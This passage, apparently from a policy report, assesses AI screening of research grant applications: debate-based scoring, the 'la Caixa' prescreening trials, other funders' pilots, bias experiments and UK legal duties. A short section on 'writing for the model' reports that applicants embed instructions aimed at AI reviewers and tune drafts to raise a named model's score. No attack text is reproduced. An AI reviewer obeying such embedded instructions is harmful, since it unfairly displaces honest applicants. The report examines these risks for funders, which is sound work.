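Some evidence also supports using debate to score written work. Yu reviews four systems in which models with different roles discuss a text before scoring it. In one of them, CourtEval, a grader gives a first score, a critic challenges it, a defender answers the critic, and the grader then revises the score. All four systems agreed with human ratings better than a single model did. For ChatEval, the correlation was roughly 10% to 16% higher, and the benefit shrank when all the models had the same persona.

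The texts were mostly summaries, chatbot replies and short answers, which are much easier to judge than a research plan. ChatEval was also compared with a single model, so some of its gain may come from having several opinions rather than from the discussion. Even if the whole gain carried over to the UKRI data, the correlation with reviewers would rise only from 0.26 to about 0.29 or 0.30. Averaging three models with strongly correlated errors would achieve roughly the same.

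### How far this applies to grant scores

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, and Laddha and colleagues' judges could see that answer. Some parts of an application also have a correct answer, such as whether the costs add up and whether the project fits within the call's time limit. For these checks, the evidence on finding mistakes is relevant, and a well-designed debate between two good models may be worth the money.

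Whether the research is worth funding is more like a question of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied debates on 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer, using recent models including GPT-5.6. After the debate, a model's choice was the same as before in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Yet the tone of the discussion depended heavily on the instructions. The models said they strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when told to test each other's positions. A funder could therefore show a rejected applicant a transcript full of vigorous argument as evidence of careful review, even though the argument had almost no effect on the outcome.

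A score from 1 to 6 with decimals can shift more easily than a choice between fixed options, so scores might change more in grant debates than answers did in Qian's. But these changes are only useful if they improve the scores, and in the conference-paper test described earlier, they brought the models' ratings no closer to the human ones.

Suppose three models score an application 3, 4 and 5, a mean of 4. If each model conforms by moving its score halfway towards the mean, the scores become 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The mean is still 4, and the debate has only increased the apparent level of agreement. But if the first model keeps its score at 3, the scores become 3, 4 and 4.5, and the mean falls to 3.83. After enough rounds, the other two scores end up close to 3. The model that changes its score least therefore decides the result, whether or not it is the most accurate. When scores bunch as tightly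 as the AI scores in the UKRI data, a shift of 0.17 can easily move an application across the cut-off.

The little evidence on longer open-ended work also favours simpler methods. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), three AI judges rated 20 outputs from five methods, and all three put unstructured debate last. A more structured discussion did better but still scored below a single model. This is weak evidence because there were only four outputs per method, and the task was to produce answers rather than to judge them.

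Debate may be more useful when a person makes the final decision. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. Advice from only one side did not help (accuracy went from 51% to 49%). For a funder, this would mean giving the person who checks rejections a case for and against each one, instead of a single AI review explaining why the application failed.

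A funder that uses debate should keep the scores the models gave beforehand. Applications on which the models initially disagreed are natural candidates for human review, and the scores after the debate may no longer show which ones those were.

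## AI screening in use at other funders

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, one of the largest charities in southern Europe, has used AI to screen biomedical research proposals since 2023. Its system is the closest precedent for CRANE's triage because it also removes proposals before expert review. But it removes far fewer, and two people read each proposal before the foundation rejects it. The foundation also tested the system during a normal funding round before relying on it.

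The foundation's health programme pays up to €500,000 to one organisation or €1 million to a consortium. Three or four outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, the best proposals go to interview, and roughly one in twenty wins a grant. The foundation turned to AI partly because reviewers said they often received weak and immature proposals, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which quotes a report in *Nature*.

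### Three models and two readers

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe the system from the inside, since they work for the foundation and its contractors. It has five steps:

1. The foundation trains three models on the full scientific text of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. It leaves out personal data.
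2. It divides the past proposals into three classes by score. In 2023 the bottom class was everything below 5.54 and the top class everything above 6.19.
3. Each model predicts the class of every new proposal. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.
4. Two experts who have served on the programme's selection committees read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to full review with the rest.
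5. The foundation retrains the models every year with the latest proposals.

The three models, two versions of BioLinkBERT and one called BioELECTRA, are small language models specialised in biomedical text. They detect statistical similarities with proposals that scored badly in the past, so they can flag a good proposal simply because it is unusual. Unlike the LLMs in the UKRI test, they don't follow a list of criteria or write a review.

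The team also built a tool that shows which parts of a proposal affect the prediction. It runs the models on each section alone, then on the whole text with that section left out. In one example, the proposal's score rose when the tool left out the section on ethical and social issues. A checker can use this to decide which section to look at, but still has to work out what is wrong with it.

Requiring all three models to flag a proposal makes the system more cautious, though less than it might seem. In a 2022 trial on 546 proposals, all three models flagged 116, at least two flagged 160 and at least one flagged 216. Each model therefore flagged 164 on average, or 30% of the proposals. If three independent models had each flagged 30%, all three would have flagged the same proposal in only about 15 cases. Some of the extra overlap is welcome, because all three models should flag weak proposals.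 But they were all trained on the same past proposals, and two of them are almost identical, so they probably make some of the same mistakes too.

### The trial and the live rounds

During the 2022 trial, the foundation sent all 546 proposals through the normal review without showing reviewers the AI's verdicts. This let the foundation see afterwards how the flagged proposals had done.

One of the 116 won a grant. The foundation funds 25 to 33 projects in a typical year, according to *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on AI for research funders. At that rate, 116 proposals picked at random would have included about five to seven winners, and the chance of picking no more than one would have been below 2%. The models were much better than random selection at finding proposals that would not win a grant.

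It is harder to say how much better. By the earlier calculation, cutting 20% of applications loses 3% of the top tenth at a correlation of 0.5 and 9% at 0.25. Losing one winner out of about 30 is close to the first figure, but a single case can't rule out the second.

The human check performed worse in the trial than the models. The checkers reinstated 30 flagged proposals, none of which reached the interviews, and agreed to reject the one flagged proposal that later won a grant. The foundation had also given them 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and they would have rejected one that went on to win. Both of these winners were very different from the projects that usually succeed. The flagged one had also divided the expert reviewers, some of whom thought its impact would be too local.

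The foundation began using the system for real the following year.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by AI | Reinstated by people | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 (21%) | 30 (26% of flagged) | 86 (16% of all) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 (20%) | 35 (36%) | 63 (13%) |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 (17%) | 46 (38%) | 76 (11%) |

*The rejections in the trial were hypothetical.*

The 2025 figures come from the *Nature* report that Briefly quotes. After the 76 rejections, 638 proposals went to specialists and 34 won funding. The "la Caixa" Foundation's announcement, *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million* (2025), gives the same totals for proposals and awards.

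### What a 38% reinstatement rate means

The 38% is not an error rate for the algorithms, because the models predict that a proposal will score badly, whereas a checker only has to think it might have a chance. In the two earlier rounds, the models were mostly right about the proposals that checkers reinstated. Of those 65 proposals, one reached the interviews and none won a grant. About 80 proposals a year reached the interviews, so 65 average proposals would have produced about ten.

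The rule for reinstatement also pushes the rate up, because one doubtful reader is enough. If the two readers' doubts were unrelated, each would have needed to doubt only 21% of the flagged proposals to reinstate 38% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.21)² = 0.38

If the two readers always agreed, each would have doubted the full 38%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

The rate shows that the checkers at least sometimes judge proposals independently of the AI. After the trial, several of them worried that knowing the AI's verdict would influence them, and some wanted the foundation to hide it. The foundation refused, because a checker who didn't know the verdict would have to review every proposal in full. Instead, it stressed that rejecting a good proposal does more harm than sending a weak one to review. This may be why the reinstatement rate rose from 26% to 36% the next year. But the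 rate would also have risen if the models had started to flag better proposals, and the rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to know how many of the 46 proposals reinstated in 2025 reached the interviews.

It is still unclear whether the checkers reinstate the right proposals. In the trial, only one winner was among the flagged proposals, and the checkers missed it. A good algorithm flags few winners, so even a skilled checker would rarely have one to reinstate. A check would matter much more after a cut like CRANE's, but it would also be harder, because the checkers would have to pick out good applications from many average ones.

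Some of the checkers doubted that the system was worth the trouble. In 2025 two people had to read each of 122 proposals, which meant 244 short reads. They rejected 76, which saved about 228 full reviews. A short read takes much less time than a full review, so the foundation still saves time, but the screening cuts the number of full reviews by only 11%. Some checkers suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed the first screening. The foundation decided against it because about 30% of the proposals that reached the expert reviewers were still immature.

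### What nobody can know about the 76

No specialist reviewed the 76 rejected proposals, so there is no score or funding decision to compare with the AI's assessment. If they contained winners at the same rate as the 86 in the trial, about one would have won a grant. But that estimate is based on one case, and anything from none to about five would be consistent with the trial. The models and the proposals have also changed since the trial, which took place before ChatGPT, when weak ideas were more often badly written.

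The gap in the data could also affect later rounds. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions of the models to treat rejected proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though no specialist has scored them. If the system wrongly rejects an unusual project one year, it may learn to reject similar projects the next. The two checkers are the main protection against this, but in the trial they also rejected the unusual winner.

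The foundation could find out more by sending ten randomly chosen rejected proposals to full review each year. This would add about 30 reviews, compared with roughly 1,900 in the 2025 round. The ten would probably include no winners, but their scores would show whether they belonged in the bottom class.

A false rejection now has more serious consequences for applicants than it used to. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 allowed researchers whose proposals failed the AI-assisted check to apply again the next year. The foundation's current *Health Research Call* bars anyone who led a proposal rejected at this stage from leading one in the next edition. The same ban applies to leaders of proposals that score below 6 in full review, so failing a short check has the same consequence as a low score from several expert reviewers.

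### An LLM against a list of keywords in India

Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tested whether a simpler kind of computer screening could pick out proposals that matched the aims of an Indian national programme's call, which favoured research on policy over research on technology. The test was retrospective and used 959 proposals, of which a committee had already sent 323 to expert review and rejected 636.

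The researchers compared two methods, both using only each proposal's stated objectives. One searched for keywords people had chosen to reflect the call's priorities. The other used an LLM to assess whether the objectives fitted the call's themes, and automatically excluded proposals with certain out-of-scope phrases.

| | Keywords | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals kept | 370 (39%) | 244 (25%) |
| Committee's choices kept | 255 (79%) | 148 (46%) |
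| Committee's choices wrongly removed | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejects wrongly kept | 115 | 96 |
| Share of kept proposals that the committee had chosen | 69% | 61% |

The second row gives each method's recall, the share of the committee's choices that it kept. The LLM rejected more than half of the committee's choices, but it beat chance, since a lottery that kept 25% of the proposals would on average have kept 25% of those choices.

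Part of the difference between the methods arose because the LLM was stricter, and a stricter screen usually has lower recall. Strictness should also have given the LLM higher precision, but its precision was lower than that of the keyword search. The keywords therefore performed better overall, and a more lenient LLM would probably not have closed the gap.

The result is surprisingly poor, since judging fit to the call seems well suited to an LLM. But the objectives alone may not show whether a project is mainly about policy, and some of the 175 errors may come from the automatic exclusions, for which the model wasn't responsible. Nagarajappa and colleagues accept that other models and instructions might do better. The committee had also only chosen proposals for further review, so most of the 175 might not have won funding.

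The results suggest that it would be safer to reject only the proposals that both the keywords and the LLM reject. The two methods agreed on rejecting 495 proposals, or 52% of the total, which is about the same share as CRANE removed. Rejecting only those would have lost at most 68 of the 323 chosen proposals (21%), because the keywords wrongly removed no more than that. A loss of 21% is still too high for rejection without checks, but it is less than half the loss from the LLM alone.

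### Checking documents in Portugal

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two live schemes in Portugal where GPT-4o helps staff but doesn't reject any applicants.

One of the schemes refunds householders for energy-saving improvements. It received about 80,000 claims, with an average of eleven supporting documents each. GPT-4o compares the documents with the claim form. The system flags an item for the reviewer if the amounts on the invoice and the form differ, and otherwise marks it as needing no further check. Errors can waste staff time or let an invalid claim through.

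In a test on about 7,000 items from 200 claims, 88% of the results were correct, and the system almost never missed a real discrepancy. Reviewers worked about 20% faster with it. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and other changes may have contributed.

The other scheme helps small and medium-sized companies expand abroad. Applications run to more than 50 pages. GPT-4o summarises them, looks for inconsistencies and suggests scores for some sections. This use of AI comes closer to judging merit, and the results raise two concerns about triage.

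GPT-4o tended to accept what applicants said. When it classified the activities in 764 past applications as marketing or organisational, its agreement with the applicants' own labels was 0.90, but its agreement with the reviewers was only about 0.70. A model that does this would favour applicants who make the boldest claims.

The second concern is that reviewers may adopt the AI's work with few changes. For 50 old applications that people had reviewed without AI, the similarity between GPT-4o's summaries and the reviewers' averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. For 11 applications in the live call, where reviewers could use the AI summaries, it averaged 0.99. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers kept most of the AI's text, though Marques and colleagues present the increase as better alignment. Keeping the AI's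 text does little harm if the summary is good, but a person checking AI rejections would add nothing if they accepted them in the same way.

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In the energy scheme, some lost confidence in the system after minor errors or false alarms, and the researchers warn that such reviewers may stop using it.

### Ranking proposals at Stanford

Stanford Impact Labs went further than the Portuguese schemes and had AI rank proposals by merit in a tournament. It receives more than 70 short proposals a year, which reviewers from a mix of backgrounds cut to about 15 before subject experts look at them. In the tournament, AI agents first wrote background reports on each proposal, including literature reviews. Another agent then used these reports to pick the stronger proposal in each of more than a thousand pairings. The results were used to calculate Elo ratings, a system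 from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

On more than 200 past applications, the AI was about as good as the first-round reviewers at identifying the proposals that eventually won funding. The comparison favours the reviewers, because a proposal normally had to get past them to win. It may also favour the AI, because its agents may have found publications or news from the winning projects, information the original reviewers didn't have.

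The lab then tested the system during its 2025–26 round. Staff and reviewers assessed the proposals as usual, and the main decision-makers saw the AI reports shortly before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points that people had missed and influenced decisions on some borderline proposals. They cost about $200 and took two days, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round. The lab doesn't plan to save the full difference, because people will still review every proposal.

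At Stanford, people formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, so any change of mind was visible. This is an advantage over the check at "la Caixa", where the checkers know before they start reading a proposal that the AI has marked it for rejection.

### How the systems compare

| System | Share removed | Models | Does a person read each rejection? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "la Caixa" | 11% to 13% in the live rounds above | Three small models trained on past proposals | Yes, two people | Hidden trial on 546 proposals before use |
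| Indian programme | 75% by LLM or 61% by keywords, in a test only | One LLM, compared with keywords | No live rejections | 959 past proposals |
| Portuguese energy claims | None by AI | GPT-4o | Yes, people make all the decisions | Accuracy on 200 claims |
| Portuguese business grants | None by AI | GPT-4o | Yes, people make all the decisions | Summaries of 50 past applications before use |
| Stanford Impact Labs | None by AI | Several AI agents and a tournament | Yes, people review every proposal | More than 200 past applications, then a parallel run |
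| CRANE | Half | Not disclosed | No, until it agreed to reassess | None mentioned on its call pages |

CRANE could not simply have copied the "la Caixa" Foundation's system. The foundation had several years of proposals with a similar structure, scored against stable criteria. When it considered the same approach for its innovation programme, it had too few past proposals, and their format and criteria varied too much. CRANE, as a new network, had even less to learn from. The foundation's guidelines for a separate HealthCare Research Call in 2026 describe only a format check before expert review.

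An LLM can score applications without this kind of training, but a funder still needs human decisions to test it against. CRANE could have collected these decisions during the call by running its models in secret while people reviewed every application, as the foundation did in 2022. It had two more phases of funding left, so it could then have decided whether to use the models in the next phase.

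## Who loses at the cut: tests of bias

A hidden trial like the "la Caixa" Foundation's can show a funder how many good applications its AI would reject. The funder also needs to know whether those rejections fall more heavily on some applicants than on others. There are three separate questions here:

- Do groups of applicants pass the cut at different rates? A lower pass rate for one group at the same cut is known as adverse impact.
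- Does the AI treat equally good applications alike, whoever wrote them?
- Is the AI more or less biased than the people it replaces?

Different tests of bias can give different answers. One group may make the cut less often because more of its members are applying for the first time, even if the AI treats everyone alike. A biased AI could still be an improvement if the human reviewers were more biased.

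### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in pass rates

Suppose two groups send in equal numbers of applications. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but group A's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A 50% cut falls midway between the two averages, so the pass rates are:

Group A: Φ(0.15) = 56%

Group B: Φ(−0.15) = 44%

As before, Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The same gap in scores matters more as the cut gets harsher:

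| Share rejected | Group A's pass rate | Group B's pass rate | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 76% | 90% |
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 79% |
| 80% | 24% | 16% | 66% |

A single small call is unlikely to reveal a gap like this. With 60 applications, 30 from each group, we would expect about 17 from group A and 13 from group B to pass. But even if the AI treated the groups identically, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 44% of the time. The usual significance test requires a split of at least 20 to 10, and a real gap of 0.3 would produce a split that uneven in only about 8% of calls. Group B would come out ahead in about 11% of calls despite the gap.

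A funder would need about 540 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap from pass rates. Comparing scores would take about 350, because a pass or fail contains less information than a score, but that figure would rise to about 970 if group B supplied only a tenth of the applications. If CRANE received only a few dozen applications, even a full breakdown by gender or university would not show whether the triage was fair.

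### Bias among human reviewers

The best-known evidence of bias in grant review comes from the Swedish fellowship competition whose applications Sandström and Thelwall later gave to LLMs. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) found that 16 of the 62 men won a fellowship (26%), compared with 4 of the 52 women (8%). Reviewers scored women 5% to 10% lower on average on each of three criteria. The council then multiplied the three scores, which left women's final scores 19% lower.

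To test whether this was bias, Wennerås and Wold compared the scores for scientific competence with applicants' publication records. They gave each paper points according to how often other researchers cited its journal. The average applicant had 40 points, and a woman needed 64 more than a man to get the same competence score. They summarised this as a woman having to be 2.5 times as productive. Applicants with ties to a committee member got a bonus about as large as the one for being male, even though the rules barred that member from scoring them.

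The gender result now looks much less certain. In *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?*, Sandström describes a reanalysis of the archived records that reproduced the original calculations, but the effect largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between committees and fields, some of which published mainly in national journals. Earlier, in *Reproducibility*, Sandström (2024) reported errors in the dataset and found a disadvantage for men after adjusting the figures. With only 114 applicants, the result evidently depends a good deal on how the analyst adjusts for field. Sandström stresses that none of this rules out gender bias in grant review.

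Before building its screening system, the "la Caixa" Foundation checked its past reviews for biases, including gender and geographic bias. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that it found no evidence of systematic bias, but they don't give the figures.

The evidence from journals, which judge papers rather than applications, points more clearly to bias in favour of prestigious universities. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, hiding authors' identities reduced the acceptance rate for those from top institutions. A study of 145 journals found no systematic disadvantage for women.

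Even a small bias at the cut can have lasting effects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers who scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again.

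### Changing only the name or the university

To test a model for bias, researchers give it the same text several times, changing only one detail about the author. Any difference in the average score must come from that detail. Most of these experiments use research papers because grant applications are confidential.

Howell and colleagues took ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading American journal. They attached 40 invented names and four real universities to each paper and had GPT-4o-mini judge it, first as an editor and then as a reviewer. Two of the universities, Harvard and Stanford, were prestigious, and the other two were little-known universities in the same states.

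Affiliation with a little-known university lowered the quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the share of recommended rejections from 6.7% to 7.2%, though this result is statistically fragile. The overall effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less. But the gap in recommended rejections between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the little-known universities than at the prestigious ones.

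AI scores bunch so tightly that even a 1% penalty may matter. In the first EPSRC call that Thelwall and colleagues studied, 1% of Gemma 3 27B's mean score was 0.047 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. If half the applicants received this penalty, a cut that passed half of all applicants would pass 47% of the penalised group and 53% of the rest. This is only an illustration, since it applies a penalty from one model's marks for papers to another model's marks for applications. The real effect could be larger, because the ten papers were already good enough to publish, and Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline work.

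In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with nine models and 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They compared each paper's rating when it was attributed to eight highly ranked universities with its rating when it was attributed to eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but in most comparisons the two ratings were the same.

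Those ties hid much of the bias. Before a model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose a prestigious university raises the probability of a 6 from 60% to 70% and lowers that of a 5 from 40% to 30%. The most likely rating is still 6, but the average weighted by probability rises from 5.6 to 5.7. Macharla Vasu and colleagues reported both measures for seven of the models. These are the results for three of them on accepted papers:

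| Model | Measure | Higher with the stronger university | Higher with the weaker university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Most likely rating | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| | Weighted average | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small | Most likely rating | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| | Weighted average | 65.3% | 29.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Most likely rating | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| | Weighted average | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |

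This matters for funders because averaging many runs of a model gives roughly the same result as the weighted average. If the model can see the applicant's university, the averaging that brings out small differences between applications will also bring out small biases.

The models also gave higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 papers at top venues than to authors with none. This is harder to call bias in a grant competition, since funders ask whether the team can deliver the project. But it could work against schemes meant to help newcomers, such as CRANE's.

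Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, included research grants, but used invented candidates instead of real applications. Four small or older models scored otherwise identical candidates in 30 scenarios, six of them about health research grants. Across all 30, a prestigious university added 0.19 points out of 10 and a developed country added 0.13, while the ethnic origin of the name had no measurable effect. In the six grant scenarios, prestige added 0.13 and country 0.10. Neither of these two effects was statistically significant, but six scenarios are too few to rule out effects of that size.

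None of these experiments gave the same texts to human reviewers. Howell and colleagues say they therefore can't tell whether the model's prestige bias is stronger or weaker than people's. It is still an open question whether AI would assess grant applications more fairly than the people it would replace.

### Field, length and gender in real papers

Studies of real papers show which groups of papers score lower, though unlike experiments they can't isolate the cause. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini score 117,650 published articles from their titles and abstracts. Newer articles scored higher in all 26 fields. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest averages, and veterinary science had the lowest. Articles from the ten countries that publish most tended to score higher, with India the main exception, and English-speaking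 countries had no clear advantage. Year, country and length together explained only about 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

Articles with longer abstracts also scored higher. Thelwall and Kurt think this is mostly because weaker journals and short reports tend to have shorter abstracts, so length may not affect the score directly. A funder that sets much lower word limits for small projects than for large ones, as CRANE does, still has reason to check whether length affects its scores. Scores also differ between fields, which is a problem for any call that covers several disciplines. Thelwall and Kurt suggest dividing each score by the average for its field and year, but a small call may have only a few applications in each field to average.

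In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) ranked 89,744 articles from the UK's 2021 national assessment of university research, once by ChatGPT's scores and once by the assessment's, within each of 34 subject areas. ChatGPT did not see the authors' names. Compared with the assessment's ranking, ChatGPT's favoured articles with a male first author in 23 areas and those with a female first author in 11. Most of the differences were small, but 13 were statistically significant, and 11 of those favoured men.

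The official ranking is only approximate, because the assessors destroyed individual articles' scores and Kousha and Thelwall had to use departmental averages. But a model can produce a gender gap without knowing anyone's gender. Earlier studies found that ChatGPT gives higher scores to experiments and statistics and lower ones to surveys, while women in some fields are more likely to use interviews and other qualitative methods. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether those methods deserve lower scores.

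### Text written by AI

A model may also respond to how an application is written. In experiments reported in *Style over Substance?* (2026), an LLM rewrote papers without changing their research content, and the new wording alone affected the reviews that LLMs gave them. This could hurt people who write in a second language, since their texts are more likely to seem badly written, as Carbonell Cortés and colleagues point out.

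The evidence that LLMs favour text written by LLMs is mixed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), several models working as reviewers preferred papers written by LLMs to papers written by people. Human judges then compared the 15 pairs of papers on similar topics with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the LLM paper 33%. These percentages match 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The models' preference was also most extreme on these pairs, so their other judgements may have been closer to people's.

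*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) tested papers that people had written with some help from an LLM, which is closer to how most applicants work. It compared AI-generated reviews with the original human ones for 60 of these papers and 480 written without such help. The AI reviews were much more generous to both groups, but not significantly more generous to the LLM-aided papers. With only 60 such papers, the test could easily have missed a moderate preference.

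If the models are biased towards AI-assisted writing, this would create adverse impact against applicants who don't use AI. Suppose half the applicants use it and their scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations as a result. Only 44% of the others would then pass a cut that keeps the top half, even if their projects were just as good. Some of them may have avoided AI because their employer forbids it or a partner's data is confidential.

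But using AI to write applications could also make the competition fairer by helping people who struggle with written English. Human reviewers may reward AI-assisted writing too, as the higher success rate at the NIH suggests. The advantage would disappear if everyone used AI equally well.

### Unusual ideas and new topics

The "la Caixa" trial showed that both people and models trained on past decisions can miss an unusual project. An LLM that was never given the funder's past decisions can't mark a proposal down for differing from them, but it was still trained on existing text, which contains little about a new subject.

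Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a new virus. Experts would see its importance at once, but a model whose training data ended before the outbreak might miss it. They also worry that commercial models could reflect their makers' political priorities, which could affect research on sensitive subjects such as gender identity.

Human reviewers are not reliably open to new ideas either. Howell and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviewers' biases can be stronger when work is interdisciplinary or unconventional. Trattner and LaRosa describe a subtler problem. In their example, a researcher wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers, but there is no dataset and no agreed way to measure success, so a rival project on English looks more feasible. If feasibility decides every competition, nobody builds the dataset. A model that applies the funder's criteria consistently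 would keep ranking the more feasible project higher.

### Writing for the model

Applicants have always written for their reviewers, but if a funder names the open-weight model it uses, they can also score their own drafts with it and revise until the score rises. Some of these revisions will improve the project, but others will only add wording that raises the score. *Style over Substance?* warns that authors could exploit this deliberately.

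Some authors go further and put instructions to the model in their text. Howell and colleagues mention research on such attacks, which also found that AI reviewers penalise authors for admitting limitations. This penalty is a concern for calls like CRANE's, which asked applicants to describe the main risks of their projects, because the most candid applicants might have lost marks. A funder can remove text hidden from human readers, but it can't easily tell when an applicant has left out an awkward risk.

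Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider manipulation a minor problem for their system, because a nonsensical proposal that got past the AI would fail at expert review and waste only a little of the experts' time. This is true when the AI rejects only applications it judges weak. Under a fixed 50% cut, however, every application that passes because it was manipulated displaces another, which the experts never see, even if they later reject the manipulated one.

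### When many funders use the same model

A researcher who fails with one funder can normally try another, whose reviewers will have different tastes. This works less well if both funders use the same model. Suppose a researcher sends different projects to four funders, and each funder's AI rejects half of its applications. The chance of four rejections depends on how strongly the four scores correlate:

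| Correlation between the scores | Chance of rejection by all four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |

The middle figure comes from a property of normal distributions. If *n* scores all correlate with one another at 0.5, the chance that they all fall below the midpoint is 1/(*n* + 1).

Some correlation is fair, because good researchers tend to write good applications. But if the model marks down something irrelevant, such as a writing style, that would count against the applicant at all four funders, and none of them would see a pattern in its own figures. In the *LLM-REVal* experiments, AI reviewers kept giving some human-written papers low scores through several rounds of simulated revision. Human reviewers had given those papers middling scores, and ICLR had accepted one of them.

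In the Swedish data, two human panels agreed with each other more closely than two different models did, so replacing panels with a variety of models might have given applicants more second chances. But if every funder used the same model with similar instructions, an applicant who sent the same project to each would get nearly the same score every time.

### What funders can do

The simplest protection is to hide who the applicants are. Howell and colleagues strongly recommend this because a model works only from the text it is given, whereas human reviewers often recognise a well-known author even when the name is removed. They also argue that hiding identities is more reliable than telling a model to be fair.

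But deleting the name may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers in the experiment, and the researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts to prevent this. Unpublished applications should be harder to recognise, but they contain other clues. EPSRC, for example, asks applicants to explain in the approach section how their research environment, including its location, will help the project succeed. A funder could remove such details, have the AI score only the idea and the method, and leave people to assess the team and its facilities. This would still not guarantee equal pass rates, as the gender gap in the blinded national assessment data shows.

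Funders can also audit their systems. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest checking whether women lead a larger share of the flagged proposals than of all proposals. For a small funder, a swap test is more practical. The funder scores each application twice, changing only the university, and compares the scores. Suppose the change lowers scores by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and randomness in the model makes the difference vary between applications with a standard deviation of 0.6. About 35 applications would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing two groups of applicants would take 350. The test has to use the same averaged scores as the real ranking, since single whole-number ratings can hide a bias. It should also cover more than names, because a model can treat all names alike and still favour prestigious universities. A funder can't swap an applicant's topic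 or method without changing the project, so the test can't cover those.

A mixture of models would help with some biases but not others. In the tests by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, some models tended to favour men and others women, so their gender biases might partly cancel out. All nine models favoured prestigious universities, so averaging their scores would leave that bias in place. A mixture would also partly protect applicants from any single model's quirks, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

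AI could also be used to check for human bias, as Thelwall and colleagues and Sandström and Thelwall both suggest. A funder would compare AI scores with reviewers' scores and look again at applications where they differ sharply. However, at the correlation of 0.26 found in the UKRI data, about 42% of applications would be in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Most of these disagreements would be noise, so a single one is weak evidence of bias. A pattern across hundreds of applications would be more informative, especially for biases that a blinded model can't share, such as favouring applicants who have worked with a panel member.

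## Notice, confidentiality, human decision and appeal

A funder could use an AI unfairly even if it ranked applications accurately and without bias. Applicants also want to know beforehand how the funder will judge them, to have their ideas kept confidential, to have a responsible person decide, and to get reasons and a way to contest the result. UK law supports each of these demands up to a point, through general rules on data and public bodies rather than rules written for research grants.

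### Which rules reach a university-run network

UKRI is a public body, so most of these rules plainly apply to it. CRANE's position is less clear. A research network is usually a project rather than a legal person, so its legal duties fall on whichever university runs it. CRANE's leaders work for several universities, but a court would probably treat Oxford, where the network is based, as the responsible university.

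| Rule | What it requires | UKRI | University-run network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Safeguards when a machine alone makes a significant decision about someone | Yes | Yes, probably through the host university |
| Public sector equality duty | Considering how a policy affects groups such as women or disabled people | Yes | Probably, through the host university |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A public record of algorithms that strongly influence decisions | Probably | No, but it can choose to publish one |
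| Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Answers to requests for recorded information | Yes | Yes, through the host university |

### Being told beforehand

Under data protection law, an organisation that will make significant decisions about people by automated means has to tell them so when it collects their data. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

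A grant application is almost certainly the applicant's personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data, and British courts still generally follow EU rulings from before Brexit. A grant application is at least as personal as an exam script because it includes the researcher's track record.

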